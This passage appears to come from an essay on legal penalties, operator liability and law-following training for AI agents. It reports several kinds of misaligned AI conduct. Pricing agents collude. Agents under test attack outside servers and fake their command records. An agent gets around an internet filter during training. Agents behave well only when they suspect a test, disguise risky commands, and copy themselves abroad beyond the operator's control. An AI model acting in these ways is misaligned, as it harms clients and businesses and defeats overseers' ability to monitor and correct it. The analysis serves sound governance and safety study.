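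Agents can respond to a penalty without knowing it exists. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two agents set prices for 300 rounds and secretly subtracted a penalty from their profits when prices stayed too high. The agents' prices fell, although their written plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have learned from the lower profits. This kind of learning needs repeated small losses, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a client's records for the first time.

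A third experiment, described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), had a much weaker result. The pricing agents' extra profit hardly changed when they faced fines from a "Warden", another copy of the same model.

| Experiment | Measure of collusion | No intervention | Warning or ban only | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
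| Garra | Price, from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* | Profit, from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The Warden's fines were generally only a few percent of profit, which may explain why they had so little effect. But the experiments also used different models and markets, and Garra ran each condition only seven times. In the Warden experiment, adjusting the model's internal activity as it reasoned was more effective than fining it, and reduced the measure to 0.01. A developer could use such a method to prevent collusion without relying on fines to deter the agent.

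In all three experiments, the agents' main instruction was to maximise profit, so any fine on the firm also worked against the agent's goal. The results are good evidence that penalties can influence an agent whose goal is to make money for its operator, but they provide very little evidence about an agent with a different goal.

A better test for misaligned agents would give them a goal unrelated to money, such as solving a puzzle, and vary only the fine their user would pay if the agents took a forbidden shortcut. If the agents took the shortcut just as often when the fine rose from $100 to $1,000,000, *w* would be close to zero. The researchers would also have to check that the agents had noticed the fine and believed it was real.

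### What drove the agents at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of what real agents care about. METR's investigation, by Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents mainly wanted to understand how their test was scored. A fine on OpenAI wouldn't have made that information less useful to them, so it could have influenced them only if they cared at all about OpenAI's losses or expected OpenAI to react in a way that hurt their scores.

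The agents don't seem to have given OpenAI's interests much weight, since they also attacked its servers. But they may not have thought of this as harming OpenAI, and an agent in a test might assume that breaking into systems is part of the task.

OpenAI's legal exposure was the same whatever an individual agent did, so it can't explain why some agents joined the attack and others didn't. Some of those that stayed out may have finished before the attack or never seen the plan, rather than refused to take part.

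A penalty on the agents' scores would have been more relevant. OpenAI could have given zero to any agent that left the test environment, much as Zaman and colleagues subtracted points for lying. But this would have deterred the agents only if they expected OpenAI to catch them. Some had faked records of their commands, and a zero is less likely to deter an agent that thinks it can fool the scorer. Training with such penalties could also teach agents to hide their violations better if the monitoring often misses them.

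### What OpenAI and Anthropic did afterwards

The companies responded by taking preventive measures. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three organisations, stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

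These measures didn't stop every escape. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got around a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much wider pause. It later shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

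How much of this was due to the law is unclear. The companies were probably not responding to an actual penalty, since no court had ordered either one to pay for the break-ins, and the nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI only at the end of September, after the August pauses. But companies also act to avoid penalties they expect. California had already barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, and Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

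Safety concerns and reputation are at least equally plausible motives for the pauses. OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out that its next model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, which was a reason to strengthen controls whatever the law required. Customers might also avoid a company whose agents attack other businesses. The pauses alone don't show which motives were behind them, because each would favor pausing. If LASST's suit ever makes internal messages public, they could help by showing whether lawyers, safety staff or sales managers asked for the pauses, and why.

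If reputation was the main reason for pausing, legal penalties could matter more for companies that few people have heard of. Such a company might lose little public trust after an incident, so without liability it would have less reason to pause.

### Kolt's argument and agents trained to obey the law

Kolt doubts that the methods employers use on people, such as pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, will work on fast AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret. The experiments support part of this. A bonus or a fine is useless if it has nothing to do with the agent's goal, and an operator that can't tell what an agent's goal is doesn't know which incentive to use. But Kolt seems too pessimistic about agents that do pursue their operator's profit, since several models changed their behaviour when a fine made a choice unprofitable.

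One alternative is to train the agent itself to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their principals want them to. They worry that a perfectly loyal agent could commit crimes on request. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on agents without necessarily giving them rights.

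*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly suggests training agents to be loyal to their principal except when that would mean breaking the law.

In the formula, this training adds a cost *v* for breaking the law:

gain > *w* × *S* + *d* × *k* + *v*.

In the database example, any *v* above $2,000 would stop the agent. Unlike the other terms, *v* doesn't depend on what happens to the operator, whether anyone notices, or how long the agent lasts. So it could stop even the indifferent agent that ends with its task, an agent that no penalty on the operator can deter.

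Some models already behave a little like this. In the purchasing test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule regardless of the size of the fine. But when the rule was mildly worded and the fine was small, an urgent deadline cut GPT-OSS's compliance to 9% and Qwen's to zero. An instruction to obey the law whatever a user said fully restored Qwen's compliance but raised GPT-OSS's to only 45%.

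Current agents obey the law less reliably than people in at least one area. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents and people infringed copyright at similar rates under neutral instructions. When told explicitly to respect intellectual property, agents were much more likely than people to choose copyrighted material. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law when users make ordinary requests. It doesn't cover tasks with several dependent steps, so an agent might pass it and still hack a server when its first plan fails.

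An AI can obey the law and still act against the law's purpose. For example, an AI with the goal of making as much profit as it legally can might find loopholes that no human had thought of. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that sanctions wouldn't prevent this, because the AI wouldn't be breaking any rule. It would need to feel bound by the law's purpose, and researchers don't know how to train that or how to tell whether an AI has it or is only behaving well during a test.

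Penalties on operators can still support law-following agents by giving companies a reason to buy them. In the running example, the developer's $5,000-per-customer fix, which cut the chance of damage from 10% to 4%, could include training the agent to ask before it deletes anything. The agent wouldn't need to know about the penalty, because the company and the developer would already have responded to it.

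### When prevention is not enough

Supporters of operator liability can reply that deterring the agent is unnecessary because the operator can block its dangerous commands, just as a factory owner can make a machine safer. This reply is convincing when the operator knows about the danger and can prevent it cheaply. In the earlier example, the $10,000 certificate that kept the agent from deleting records was worth buying regardless of the agent's goals.

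The case for penalizing the operator is less convincing when the agent can get around the precaution. Suppose the agent disguises its riskiest commands, so human checks cut the chance of damage from 10% to only 8%. If the checks save the company an average of $20,000 a year but cost $30,000, the company will stop buying them, even though investigators trace every harm and the company can pay for it.

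Liability might still lead the company to stop using the agent if the agent earns less than the $100,000 of damage it is expected to cause each year. But if the agent earns $150,000 a year, the company keeps running it, pays for the damage and makes an average of $50,000 a year. The company's clients get compensation but keep losing their records. An agent that cared about a penalty, or about the law, might avoid most of that damage for almost nothing.

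The company also has to know how dangerous its agent is. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could lead the company to believe that the chance of damage is 1% when it is really 10%. The company would then expect effective human checks to save it only $8,000 a year and wouldn't pay $30,000 for them. A larger penalty could make up for this, but only if the company already suspected that its estimate might be wrong.

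Many agents don't hide what they are doing. In the purchasing test, 96% of the answers that broke the rule mentioned it, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem. The other 4% would have been harder to catch, and two of the most obedient models had the highest shares of these silent violations. An operator that chose a model only because it rarely broke rules might therefore find the violations that did occur harder to detect.

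If an agent copies itself to a computer abroad, outside its operator's control, the operator can no longer prevent harm by restricting or retraining that copy. A fine might persuade the operator to secure its next agent better, but the escaped copy would change its behaviour only if it still gave some weight to the operator's losses, had learned to obey the law, or expected somebody else to shut it down.
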